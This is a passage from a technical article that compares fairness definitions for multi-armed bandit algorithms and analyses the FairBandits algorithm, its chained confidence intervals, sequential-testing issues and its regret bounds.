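The split depends heavily on the merit function. If merit is the square of the mean, the split is 61/39, and if it is the tenth power, 90/10. Ordinary reward maximization is the limiting case of an infinitely steep function. The split also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the differences between arms unchanged, but with f(μ) = μ the split becomes 53/47. Meritocratic fairness depends only on the order of the means, so neither a steeper merit function nor a shift in rewards affects it.

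Calibrated fairness does not quite match the rule of Wang and colleagues, although they describe it as a special case. For arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, their rule with merit equal to the mean gives selection probabilities of 54.5% and 45.5%, while calibrated fairness gives 55% and 45%. Their fairness regret adds up the absolute differences between the required and actual probabilities. Because probabilities sum to 1, every shortfall has a matching surplus, so for the same target this measure is exactly twice the one used by Liu and colleagues.

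The names are confusing. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses "meritocratic fairness" to mean selecting arms in proportion to their merit, a much more demanding rule than that of Joseph and colleagues.

### A guaranteed minimum share

Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, drop merit altogether and give each arm a quota. Write N(a, t) for the number of times the algorithm has chosen arm a after t rounds, and r(a) for the arm's guaranteed fraction. An algorithm is α-fair if, for every arm and after every round,

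⌊r(a) × t⌋ − N(a, t) ≤ α

where the brackets mean rounding down. With r = 1/3 and α = 0, an arm must have had one pull by round 3 and two by round 6. A larger α lets it fall behind by that many pulls. Patil and colleagues are mainly interested in quotas below 1/K, since guaranteeing one arm more than an equal share would itself be unfair. An earlier definition by Li and colleagues (2019) required the quota only on average and in the limit of long runs. It therefore tolerated large shortfalls in any run of realistic length.

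Suppose both arms in the example have a quota of one third. The best algorithm that meets the quotas chooses arm 2 in every third round and arm 1 otherwise, for an average reward of 0.93. Even this algorithm's ordinary regret grows forever, so Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best algorithm that meets the quotas.

They have in mind cases such as online housing advertisements, where an algorithm that earns more by showing an ad to men will show it to fewer women. A quota guarantees both groups a minimum number of views. They justify quotas morally with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance," under which a rule is fair if people would agree to it without knowing their own abilities or position in society. Wang and colleagues object that quotas ignore merit, since Arm 2 would keep its third even if it never produced a reward.

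A quota also applies to actual pulls, whereas the other rules for arms apply to probabilities. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) discusses this difference. If two equally good candidates compete for one position, a coin flip is fair beforehand but not afterwards, because only one of them gets the position. If they compete many times, each wins about half the time. Patil and colleagues' guarantee holds for every sequence of pulls, so it protects an arm even from an unlucky series of flips.

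This protection can conflict with meritocratic fairness. Under the meritocratic rule, the algorithm can choose arm 2 with a probability of at most 50% in each of the first two rounds, so there is at least a 25% chance that it chooses arm 2 in neither. In that case, a quota of one third with α = 0 forces it to choose arm 2 in round 3, which favors the worse arm. So no algorithm can satisfy both rules with a failure probability below 25%. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines the two by setting quotas for groups of arms and applying meritocratic fairness within each group.

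### Two senses of equal opportunity

Rawls also held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects of success whatever their starting place in society. Meritocratic fairness applies this principle to each pair of arms in each round, with expected reward in place of talent and selection probability in place of prospects. It leaves out how people came to have their talents, since it takes an arm's current expected reward as given.

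Hardt, Price and Srebro use "equal opportunity" for a condition on group averages. Let Y = 1 mean that a person would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 that the lender grants it, and A the group (0 or 1) to which the person belongs. Equal opportunity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Among the people who would repay, the same fraction must get a loan in both groups. The condition does not restrict lending to those who would default. Unlike demographic parity, it always allows a perfect predictor.

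A lender can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other. Suppose the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying and lends to everyone above 50%. In group 0, half of the applicants have a probability of 90% and half have 20%. In group 1, half have 60% and half have 40%. The lender never prefers a worse applicant to a better one, so Joseph and colleagues' rule holds. But of the people who would repay, 82% get a loan in group 0 and only 60% in group 1, because the lender's information predicts repayment less well in group 1. Hardt and colleagues want the decision-maker to bear the burden of such uncertainty, which would also give the lender a reason to collect better data on group 1. Conversely, a lender can equalize the two percentages while turning down a safe applicant in favor of a riskier one from the same group.

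The group criterion is hard to apply to bandit problems. The algorithm observes repayment only for the loans it makes, so it cannot calculate the percentages from its own data. In the two-arm example, one could treat the arms as groups and count any positive reward as a success. The algorithm chooses before it receives a reward and has no information about the individual, so every candidate from arm 2 has the same chance of selection, π(2), whether or not they would succeed. Equal opportunity then requires π(1) = π(2), which is the rule of equal shares.

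### The criteria compared on the two arms

The table assumes that the algorithm has already learned both reward distributions, so that the differences come from the rules and not from uncertainty.

| Criterion | Allowed split between arm 1 and arm 2 | Highest average reward allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50/50 | 0.90 |
| Meritocratic fairness | from 50/50 to 100/0 | 1.00 |
| Equal treatment for equal arms only | any | 1.00 |
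| Smooth fairness (total variation, ε₁ = 2) | any | 1.00 |
| Calibrated fairness | 60/40 | 0.92 |
| Exposure in proportion to the mean | 56/44 | 0.91 |
| Minimum share of one third each | from 33/67 to 67/33 | 0.93 |
| Equal opportunity between groups, with arms as groups | 50/50 | 0.90 |

The splits required by calibrated fairness and proportional exposure also satisfy the meritocratic rule here, but calibrated fairness can violate it in other cases. If arm 2 paid 3 instead of 2, its mean would be 1.2, making it the better arm. It would still have the higher reward in only 40% of the rounds, so calibrated fairness would still require a 60/40 split in favor of arm 1, which meritocratic fairness forbids. Proportional exposure would instead require a split of about 45/55 in favor of arm 2.

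### The dispute over meritocratic fairness

Liu and colleagues object that the meritocratic rule lets the algorithm always select a group that is only slightly better on average, and that it also lets the algorithm choose at random even when one group is much better than another.

The objection about the slightly better group depends on what an arm represents. Liu and colleagues imagine an employer who hires from several groups, where each round's reward is the quality of one candidate. If the employer always hires from group 1 in the example, then 40% of the time it passes over a better candidate from group 2 because of a group average.

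One reply is Joseph and colleagues' argument that their constraint fits the decision-maker's own goal. Choosing the arm with the highest mean maximizes expected reward and never favors a worse arm. Someone who knows the means therefore loses no expected reward by being fair, and the constraint reduces reward only because the means have to be learned. Under calibrated fairness, by contrast, the employer still loses 0.08 per round even with perfect knowledge. Context weakens the objection further. If each candidate's application reveals their quality to the employer, merit belongs to the candidate and not the group, and Liu and colleagues accept that this answers their objection.

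This reply shows that the decision-maker loses little by following the rule, not that the rule is fair to the arms. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have *claims* to a good, based on need, desert or merit. Broome argues that if two people with equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that someone with only a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. His solution is a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. With claims of 1 and 0.8, the weights are 56% and 44%, the same as under proportional exposure.

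Whether this argument applies depends on what the arms are. Sellers and musicians, unlike drugs, may have a claim to fair treatment, and a rule that lets the algorithm always choose the top arm once learning is over gives them very little protection from then on.

The right measure of merit for a lottery is not obvious, though. Singh and colleagues consider an agent with a known merit of 1 and a "moonshot" agent whose merit is very high with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Their rule, like calibrated fairness, depends only on which agent has the higher merit, so the moonshot can never get more than a 1% chance of selection, however high its merit might be. They answer that a funder who wants to support such research more often should change the definition of merit, for example to the probability of a breakthrough.

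While the algorithm is still learning, the objection about random choice has a simpler answer. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 15 of 25 pulls and arm B in 12 of 25. A looks better, but a gap this large is common when two arms are equally good. An algorithm that must not favor a worse or equal arm therefore has to choose A and B with equal probability until the data show that one is better.

Not everyone agrees that arms should get equal chances when we don't know which is better. Singh and colleagues propose that an agent's chance of getting a position should match the probability, given the evidence, that the agent deserves it. On the same data, the probability that A is better is about 80%, so their rule gives 80/20 where the meritocratic rule requires 50/50. With a single position to fill, their rule is Thompson sampling, which they call perfectly fair. They developed it for rankings based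 on evidence such as reviews or grades. In a bandit problem, an unlucky arm can wait a long time for its next pull under this rule. Equal probabilities remove this danger but give the worse arm more pulls.

The meritocratic rule lets an algorithm choose between two arms by coin flip even when it knows that one is much better. Uncertainty can no longer justify treating the arms equally at that point, and Liu and colleagues are right that the rule gives the better arm weak protection. Joseph and colleagues do not claim more for it. In practice, an algorithm moves towards the better arm because it aims for low regret. An employer with no interest in the candidates' quality could satisfy the rule by always hiring by lottery.

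## Equal treatment while confidence intervals overlap

An algorithm that follows the meritocratic rule needs a test for when the data justify favoring one arm over another. Joseph and colleagues use confidence intervals for this. While the intervals of two arms overlap, the arms might be equally good, so the algorithm must select them with equal probability. Their algorithm for arms without contexts is FairBandits.

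### FairBandits line by line

FairBandits has one setting, the failure probability δ. For each arm, it keeps an estimate of the mean, a confidence interval and a pull count. It also keeps a list of the arms still in play, the *active set*. At the start, every arm is active, every estimate is 1/2, every interval runs from 0 to 1, and every pull count is zero. In each round t, the algorithm then takes four steps:

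1. It finds the active arm with the highest upper bound.
2. It keeps in the active set only the arms *chained* to that arm and removes the others for good. Two arms are *linked* if their intervals overlap, and chained if a sequence of links joins them.
3. It draws one of the active arms at random, each with the same probability, and pulls it.
4. It adds 1 to that arm's pull count n, updates the arm's average reward, and sets its interval to the average plus or minus

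B = √( ln( π²(t + 1)² / 3δ ) / 2n )

Here π is the number 3.14, not a selection probability. The other arms keep the intervals they had.

UCB1 would pull the arm found in step 1. FairBandits uses that arm only to decide which group of arms stays active, then picks an arm from the group at random. An arm that has left the active set cannot link other arms to the group.

The half-width B shrinks as the arm gets more pulls and grows slowly with the number of rounds. With δ = 0.05, the half-width is 1.67 after the first pull, so the new interval is wider than the starting one and rules out no values. Even if one arm always succeeded and the other always failed, their intervals would overlap for about 48 rounds.

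Removing an arm permanently makes sense only if the true means never change, so that an arm that is worse now stays worse. *A Regret bound for Non-stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2020) adapts the idea to rewards that drift over time. Its algorithm usually draws from the active set, but with a small probability it draws from all the arms. An arm outside the active set therefore always has some chance of being pulled, though never a higher chance than an active arm.

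### Why overlap has to be chained

Suppose arm A's confidence interval overlaps arm B's, and B's overlaps arm C's, but A's lies entirely above C's. A and B might be equally good, so the algorithm must select them with the same probability. The same applies to B and C. A and C must therefore also have the same probability, although the algorithm can be confident that A is better.

Every alternative to playing A, B and C with equal probability breaks the rule for at least one of the two unresolved pairs, A and B or B and C. If the algorithm plays A and B half the time each and drops C, it favors B over C, which may be equal. If it plays only A, it favors A over B. If it gives B a probability strictly between those of A and C, it breaks the rule for both pairs. Equal treatment of A and C is unfortunate for A, but the meritocratic rule allows it.

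A chain can include every arm. If ten arms are ranked by mean and each mean is close to the next, the top and bottom arms can have very different means and still be chosen with equal probability. Joseph and colleagues concede that the approach at first looks naive for this reason.

### Three arms with means 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4

Call the arms A, B and C, in that order, and set δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every estimate equals the true mean and that each arm has had n = t/3 pulls after t rounds.

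Two intervals of equal width separate when the gap between the averages exceeds 2B. For A and C the gap is 0.3, so B has to fall below 0.15. Squaring the formula and ignoring the difference between t and t + 1 gives

ln(65.8 × t²) < 0.015 × t

where 65.8 is π²/0.15. This first holds at t = 1,228, when each arm has had about 409 pulls. For A and B the gap is 0.2, B has to fall below 0.1, and the right-hand side becomes t/150. That condition first holds at t = 3,034, after about 1,011 pulls per arm.

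| Round | Half-width | Interval of A | Interval of B | Interval of C | Active arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.12 to 0.68 | A, B, C |
| 1,228 | 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.55 | A, B, C |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.52 | A, B, C |
| 3,034 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.50 | A |

From round 1,228 on, the intervals of A and C no longer overlap, but the algorithm keeps C because B's interval overlaps both. C gets about 600 more pulls before round 3,034, when A's interval stops overlapping B's. The algorithm then removes B and C together, although their intervals still overlap. Until then it selects each arm with probability one third, and afterwards it always selects A.

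If A and C had been the only arms, they would have separated near round 778. Adding B, which is better than C, keeps C in the lottery almost four times as long.

In a real run, the estimates fluctuate and the pull counts are only roughly equal. After a thousand pulls of each arm, the difference between two averages is typically off by about 0.02, enough to move the second separation by about 600 to 800 rounds.

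### Proof that the rule is fair

A run is *clean* if every arm's interval contains its true mean in every round. In a clean run, FairBandits never favors one arm over another whose true mean is equal or higher.

1. In any round, every active arm has the same selection probability and every removed arm has probability zero. So if the algorithm favors arm i over arm j, then i is active and j is not.
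2. Look back at the round in which the algorithm removed j. The active set never grows, so i stayed active in that round. Arm i was therefore chained to the arm with the highest upper bound, and j was not.
3. The intervals of a chained group cover one unbroken stretch of numbers. The top of this stretch is the highest upper bound of any arm in play. The interval of j doesn't touch the stretch and can't lie above it, so it lies entirely below. In particular, j's upper bound was below i's lower bound.
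4. Both intervals contain the true means, so μ(j) is at most j's upper bound, which is less than i's lower bound, which is at most μ(i). The favored arm is strictly better.

A run is clean with probability at least 1 − δ. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, an interval with half-width B misses the true mean with probability at most 6δ/(π²(t + 1)²). The algorithm computes only one new interval per round, so we can add these probabilities over the rounds. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, which is why π appears in the formula, so the total is at most δ however long the run lasts. At δ = 0.05, the interval from round 1,000 misses the true mean with probability at most about three in a hundred million.

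This last part has a small gap as Joseph and colleagues give it. The bound applies to a number of pulls fixed in advance, but in FairBandits that number is random and can depend on earlier rewards. The fix, as in the first section, is to make the bound hold for every arm and every possible pull count. An arm's pull count can't exceed the number of rounds, so the failure probability is at most 0.39δ per arm. These bounds add up to less than δ for two arms but to 1.18δ for three, which is 5.9% when δ is 5%. Running the algorithm with δ divided by the number of arms restores the guarantee. In the three-arm example, this delays both separations by about 6%, to rounds 1,309 and 3,216.

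### Why ordinary 95% intervals are not enough

Ordinary 95% intervals are each valid at one sample size only, but FairBandits acts on the first separation it finds in any round. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define the kind of interval required. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that

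Pr(the true value lies in the interval at every sample size) ≥ 1 − α

With the stated probability, the intervals contain the true means at every sample size in a run. Ordinary 95% intervals have this guarantee only at each sample size separately, so at each one the intervals may miss a true mean in 5% of runs, and these may be different runs at different sample sizes.

According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted looks at a trial's accumulating data raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each look would need a threshold of 1.07%. FairBandits may check its confidence intervals thousands of times, so the error it permits per check has to keep falling.

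*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates experiments comparing two groups of pupils with no true difference between them. Testing at the 5% level after every ten pupils per group, up to a thousand per group, produced a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 simulated experiments. The false positive rate was 5.1% with a single test at the end, and about 2% with tests designed for continuous monitoring and run at the same hundred points.

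Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that, with no limit on the sample size, an experimenter who stops the first time an ordinary test's p-value falls below its threshold will eventually declare a difference with probability 100%, even if there is none. They give an example from a commercial platform for website experiments, whose dashboard at one point showed more than 95% confidence that one of two identical versions of a page beat the other.

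These figures come from direct tests, and two arms' intervals take longer to separate by chance than a direct test takes to reach 5%. With the usual normal-approximation intervals, the intervals of two equally good arms would separate within their first thousand pulls in roughly one run in ten, twice the intended 5%, by a standard approximation that starts at the tenth pull. The 95% Chernoff–Hoeffding intervals from the first section are more cautious and would separate in under 1% of runs. But they too would eventually separate by chance in a long enough run, because their width is a fixed number of standard errors and the error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

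A false separation is also more serious here than in an ordinary experiment because the algorithm removes the arm permanently and so cannot detect the mistake.

### What overlap does not show

Separated intervals are evidence that one arm is better, but overlapping intervals are much weaker evidence that two arms are equal. Intervals may overlap even when there is good evidence that the arms differ. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (2001), Schenker and Gentleman remark that data analysts often judge a difference by whether the intervals overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this among common misinterpretations. In its example, 95% intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03.

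The reason is that independent errors partly cancel. If two averages have half-widths B₁ and B₂, the half-width of their difference is

√(B₁² + B₂²)

The overlap rule instead requires the gap to exceed B₁ + B₂, as if both averages were always off by the maximum in opposite directions. With equal half-widths B, the direct comparison requires a gap of 1.41B and the overlap rule requires 2B. If one interval is much wider than the other, the two rules require nearly the same gap. FairBandits pulls its active arms about equally often, so their intervals are about equally wide, which is the case where checking for overlap is most wasteful.

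Two quantities can differ significantly when their error bars overlap, and even scientists often miss this. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists judged a significantly different pair of bars to be equivalent because the error bars overlapped.

The overlap rule is much more cautious than a 5% test. When two equally precise averages have the same true mean, their 95% intervals separate only about 0.6% of the time at a fixed sample size, so the rule behaves like a test at the 0.6% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found a similar rate in a simulation, where 95% intervals overlapped in 99.46% of 10,000 comparisons. Its simulations suggest that checking for overlap between intervals of about 84% would approximate a 5% test.

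This caution is safe for fairness, because treating two arms equally for longer than necessary doesn't break the meritocratic rule. But the algorithm takes longer to favor the better arm, so it plays worse arms in more rounds.

### Would tighter comparisons help?

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to keep the half-width formula but compare the gap with 1.41B instead of 2B. In the three-arm example, A and C would then separate near round 561 and A and B near round 1,401, both less than half the original times.

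Better intervals help about as much. Howard and colleagues give a closed formula for a confidence sequence, which for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes

0.85 × √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α) ) / n )

The logarithm of a logarithm grows far more slowly than the ln t in FairBandits. Howard and colleagues recommend other constructions unless a simple formula is essential, and report that the best of these is at most twice as wide as ordinary intervals. At round 1,228 of the example, the FairBandits half-width is 2.2 times that of a single 95% Chernoff–Hoeffding interval, which is wider than the usual normal-approximation interval.

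A third possibility is to test directly whether one arm is better. Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, do this for success-or-failure data with a method that resembles a bet. Take one pull of A and one of C, and guess that their success rates are 0.7 and 0.4. The method multiplies a running score by a factor that depends on the two results:

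| Result of A | Result of C | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| success | failure | 1.70 |
| failure | success | 0.48 |
| success | success | 0.93 |
| failure | failure | 0.89 |

The factor is the probability of the two results under the guess, divided by their probability if both rates were 0.55, the average of the guessed rates. If A is no better than C, the expected factor is at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often anyone checks it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains this result, called Ville's inequality. Once the score reaches 1/α, the algorithm can treat A as better. A wrong guess weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it, and the method can also learn the guess from earlier pairs.

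In the example, δ = 0.05 has to cover six such tests, one for each arm against each of the others. The table gives the approximate round at which A separates from each other arm. The confidence sequences use δ/3 for each arm or pair.

| Comparison | A and C | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| FairBandits, checking for overlap | 1,228 | 3,034 |
| FairBandits half-widths, comparing the difference | 561 | 1,401 |
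| Confidence sequence, checking for overlap | 620 | 1,422 |
| Confidence sequence, comparing the difference | 304 | 699 |
| Direct betting test with correct guesses | 160 | 350 |

The last row is a best case, because a real algorithm doesn't know the success rates and would need more rounds to learn its guesses. But even the confidence sequence is more than four times as fast as the published rule, and it makes no stronger assumptions about the rewards.

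Some tighter methods need stronger assumptions. The methods Molitor and colleagues use for regression estimates rely on approximations that become accurate only as data accumulate, so an algorithm that used them to remove arms early would not be guaranteed to keep its error probability within δ. Johari and colleagues proved that their test keeps its error rate even when a bandit algorithm decides which arm to pull, but only if the average of the two success rates is known. If the experimenter has to estimate that average, the error rate rises by an unknown amount.

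Direct tests also complicate the removal step. Intervals lie on a single line, so a group that has separated from the others is always entirely above or entirely below each of them. Pairwise tests might instead show that A is better than C and C is better than B while the test between A and B is still undecided. An algorithm that kept A and B together and dropped C would then favor B over C, a better arm. A safe rule is to remove a set of arms only when the tests have shown every remaining arm to be better than every removed arm.

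But no test can remove the chain. In every row of the table, C must stay in play until A separates from B, more than twice as long as the evidence against C itself requires. Joseph and colleagues also proved that on some problems any fair algorithm must play all arms equally for a number of rounds that grows with the cube of the number of arms. Tighter comparisons can reduce the constant factor but not the cubic growth. Zhang and Wang reach a similar conclusion for arms whose rewards depend linearly on a context. While the order of two arms is unresolved, a fair algorithm must keep randomizing between them, and the extra regret this causes comes from the fairness requirement, not from any particular algorithm.

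## What the overlap rule costs

Tighter tests separate the intervals sooner, but the chain remains and adds a loss that grows with the number of arms. In the three-arm example, with means of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, equal play earns 0.533 per round on average, a loss of 1/6 per round compared with always playing arm A. FairBandits plays this way until round 3,034, so it loses about 506. After that it always plays A and loses nothing more, provided the run is clean.

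UCB1 would do much better on the same arms. It keeps the three upper bounds nearly equal, so over 3,034 rounds it would pull B about 209 times and C about 113 times. Slivkins also analyzes Successive Elimination, which falls between UCB1 and FairBandits. Like FairBandits, it plays its active arms equally, but it drops an arm as soon as that arm's interval lies entirely below another arm's, even if a third arm's interval overlaps both. The table assumes that it uses the same intervals as FairBandits.

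| Algorithm | C leaves | B leaves | Regret by round 3,034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | never | never | 76 |
| Successive Elimination | round 1,228 | round 2,384 | 320 |
| FairBandits | round 3,034 | round 3,034 | 506 |

Successive Elimination is not fair, because from round 1,228 on it favors B over C while their intervals still overlap. FairBandits avoids this but incurs another 186 in regret.

### An upper bound on the regret

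Joseph and colleagues proved that with K arms and T rounds, the regret of FairBandits is at most of order √(K³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof has four steps, in which L stands for ln(π²T²/3δ), the logarithm in the half-width formula.

1. An arm that is active in round t has been active in every earlier round, with a selection probability of at least 1/K each time. It therefore has about t/K pulls or more.
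2. With t/K pulls, the full width of its interval is at most about √(2KL/t).
3. The best arm is also active in a clean run. A chain of at most K overlapping intervals joins it to any other active arm, so the arm that the algorithm plays can be worse than the best by at most K widths, or K × √(2KL/t).
4. Adding 1/√t over all rounds gives at most 2√T. The total regret is therefore at most about K × √(2KL) × 2√T, which equals √(8K³TL).

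By chance, an arm can be pulled fewer times than step 1 allows for. Joseph and colleagues account for this shortfall, which matters only in roughly the first K² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

The chain enters in the third step. In Successive Elimination, the interval of every active arm overlaps that of the best arm directly, so the factor K disappears. Slivkins proves a regret bound of order √(KT ln T) for both Successive Elimination and UCB1, so equal play by itself doesn't raise the order of the regret. Fairness doesn't cause the √T either, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) on every problem.

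The bound can be very loose. For the three-arm example, it gives about 3,600 by round 3,034, although playing the worst arm every time would lose only 910. The bound assumes that the arms form the longest possible chain in every round.

The theorem also requires δ to be below 1/√T. With probability up to δ, some interval misses its true mean, and the algorithm may then remove the best arm for good and lose up to 1 in every later round. This adds up to δT to the expected regret, and the condition keeps that amount below √T. The example's δ of 0.05 meets the condition for only 400 rounds, so its figure of 506 applies to a run in which every interval contains its true mean, not to the average over all runs. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, lowering it from 5% to 0.1% would delay the separation only from round 3,034 to about round 3,680.

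### Why every fair algorithm needs about K³ rounds

A cleverer algorithm might escape the factor K³. Joseph and colleagues proved that on some problems it can't, whatever statistical method it uses.

Their problem has K arms with success-or-failure rewards. For each arm i, a fair coin decides whether the mean is 1/3 + i/(3K) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3K). With ten arms, the mean is 0.367 or 0.400 for arm 1, 0.400 or 0.433 for arm 2, and so on up to 0.667 or 0.700 for arm 10. Each arm's higher value is the next arm's lower value, so any two neighbours have equal means with probability 1/4. Choosing at random earns only a little more than 1/2 per round on average, while the best arm earns at least 2/3.

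A fair algorithm may treat tied arms unequally in at most a share δ of runs. The algorithm sees only rewards, not means, so the proof considers how likely ties are given the rewards. By Bayes' rule, redrawing all the means from their distribution given the rewards leaves the joint distribution of means and rewards unchanged. The probability of unfair treatment under the redrawn means must therefore be below 2δ in at least half of all runs, because otherwise its average over all runs would exceed δ.

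Now suppose that, given the rewards so far, both possible values of every arm's mean still have probability above √(2δ). For any two neighbouring arms, the lower one has its higher value and the upper one has its lower value, each with probability above √(2δ). The draws are independent, so the two arms are tied with probability above 2δ, and the algorithm must give them the same selection probability. This holds for every pair of neighbours, so the algorithm must select each of the K arms with probability 1/K.

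The average of n success-or-failure rewards is typically off by about 0.5/√n. An arm's two candidate values are 1/(3K) apart, so the error shrinks to the size of that gap after 2.25 × K² pulls. Telling the values apart reliably takes more pulls, by a factor that grows with ln(1/δ). During uniform play, each arm gets only one pull in K rounds on average, so the algorithm has to choose at random for on the order of K³ ln(1/δ) rounds. With ten arms, it loses about 0.15 in expected reward in each of those rounds.

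UCB1 needs a number of rounds of order K, ignoring logarithmic factors, to beat random choice. It only has to tell the best arms from the worst, and the gap between them stays about 1/3 however many arms there are, so a fixed number of pulls per arm is enough. A fair algorithm must first tell apart arms with neighbouring means, and the gap between those means shrinks as K grows.

### Ten arms and a hundred

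Ignoring constants, UCB1 needs 10 rounds with ten arms and a fair algorithm needs 1,000. With a hundred arms, they need 100 and a million. The actual numbers are much larger because of the constants. The table gives rough values on the ladder, assuming that estimates equal true means and that δ = 0.05 for FairBandits.

| | 10 arms | 100 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls per arm until the typical error equals one step | 225 | 22,500 |
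| Rounds of equal play that this takes | 2,250 | 2.25 million |
| Round in which FairBandits first removes an arm | 125,000 | 190 million |
| Round by which UCB1 has halved the average loss of random choice | 4,000 | 70,000 |

A platform with 100 sellers on such a ladder and a million decisions a day would choose among all of them at random for about six months. The tighter comparisons from the previous section might cut this to a quarter or less, which would still leave weeks of random choice. With ten arms, the random period after a similar cut would be tolerable for many applications.

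The ladder is a worst case, built so that every arm has a close neighbour, and real arms may be spaced very differently. But close neighbours are hard to avoid with many arms, since all the means lie between 0 and 1.

### Why fairness costs anything at all

An algorithm that already knew the means could be fair without any regret, so all the regret caused by fairness comes from having to learn them. Regret depends on the size of a mistake. If the top two arms on the ladder have means of 0.70 and 0.67, an algorithm that settles on the wrong one loses only 0.03 per round, and if they are tied it loses nothing. The meritocratic rule forbids favoring the worse arm however small the gap, and forbids favoring either of two tied arms. A fair algorithm therefore plays the two equally while their confidence intervals overlap. The second arm's interval also overlaps the third's, and so on down to an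 arm with a mean near 0.4, so the algorithm has to play all of these arms equally, and most of its rounds go to arms that are much worse than the best.

The weaker rule, which protects only arms with exactly equal means, gives the same K³ lower bound, because the proof relies only on unequal treatment of neighbouring arms with equal means.

The proof requires the algorithm to be fair for every possible set of means, in every round, with a failure probability δ below 1/8. (Above 1/8, √(2δ) exceeds 1/2, and the two values of an arm can't both have a probability that high.) It also requires the means to be unknown in advance. If the top arm were known to be at least 0.2 ahead of the rest, the ladder would no longer be a possible set of means, and the bound would not apply.

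### Arms that are well separated

FairBandits benefits from a large gap even without such a promise. If the best arm leads the second best by g, the algorithm separates it from all the others after about 2KL/g² rounds, where L is now the logarithm in that round. Doubling the gap cuts the wait to about a quarter. In the three-arm example, raising the mean of A from 0.7 to 0.9 would move the separation from round 3,034 to about round 642. Each round of equal play would add more regret, 0.3 instead of 0.17, but the total would fall from 506 to 193.

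Fairness adds a lot of regret when the arms' means decline gradually from good to bad, as on the ladder. If instead one of a hundred arms were 0.2 ahead of 99 equal ones, FairBandits would settle on the best arm after about 140,000 rounds, compared with the 190 million it needs on the ladder to remove even one arm. Its regret would then be of the same order as the gap-based bound for UCB1, which is the sum, over the inferior arms, of ln T divided by each arm's gap.

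Regret may not depend on the number of options if they share a common structure. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, consider options described by numerical features, with one unknown linear formula that gives the expected reward of each. Every reward then gives information about every option. Their algorithm FairGap compares only the two options with the highest estimates. It picks the top one if their intervals are separate and otherwise picks at random from the whole set. Its regret is of order ln T/g², where g is the smallest lead that the best option ever has over the runner-up. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues also proved that a fair algorithm can't avoid regret of order 1/g on some problems. If the options form a circle, the best one always has neighbours that are almost as good, and this chain of near-equal options runs all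 the way around, so every fair algorithm must choose at random forever.

The newest result, from Zhang and Wang, covers a fixed set of arms whose rewards depend on a context, where each arm is clearly the best in some contexts. In this setting, the lowest achievable worst-case regret rises from order log T to order log² T, a factor of about 14 at a million rounds if the constants are similar.

With two arms there can be no chain, and fairness adds little regret. FairBandits then behaves much like Successive Elimination, and the factor K³ is only 8. For smooth reward functions, Zhang and Wang show that an algorithm designed without fairness in mind already satisfies the rule with two arms. Once the data show that one arm is worse, the other must be the best, and there is no third arm left to rank.

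### Tolerating small violations

Since exact fairness adds so much regret, one might allow an algorithm a limited number of unfair rounds. Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, studied this for platforms such as Airbnb, which can't tell hosts whom to accept but could pay them to choose differently. In their model, a host picks the arm with the highest sum of average past reward and payment. If the platform sees the rewards, it can get fair choices in every round with total payments of order √(K³T).

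If it sees only the choices and there are three or more arms, fairness in every round is ruinous. At first, the platform can guarantee a fair choice only by offering a randomly chosen arm a payment so large that the hosts' own estimates don't matter. But a choice that depends only on the payment reveals nothing about the arms, so the platform is no wiser in the next round and has to pay again, forever. Allowing a number of unfair rounds of order K² ln(K/δ), which doesn't grow with T, brings the total back to order √(K³T). (With two arms, order √T is enough without any unfair rounds, because a host who turns down a well-chosen payment reveals which arm is better.)

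So a few violations can make up for missing information, but this scheme does nothing about the K³. There is also a moral objection, which Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) raise in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that forgiving unfairness while an algorithm learns may mean badly mistreating the people it learns from, particularly if the learning is long or never ends.

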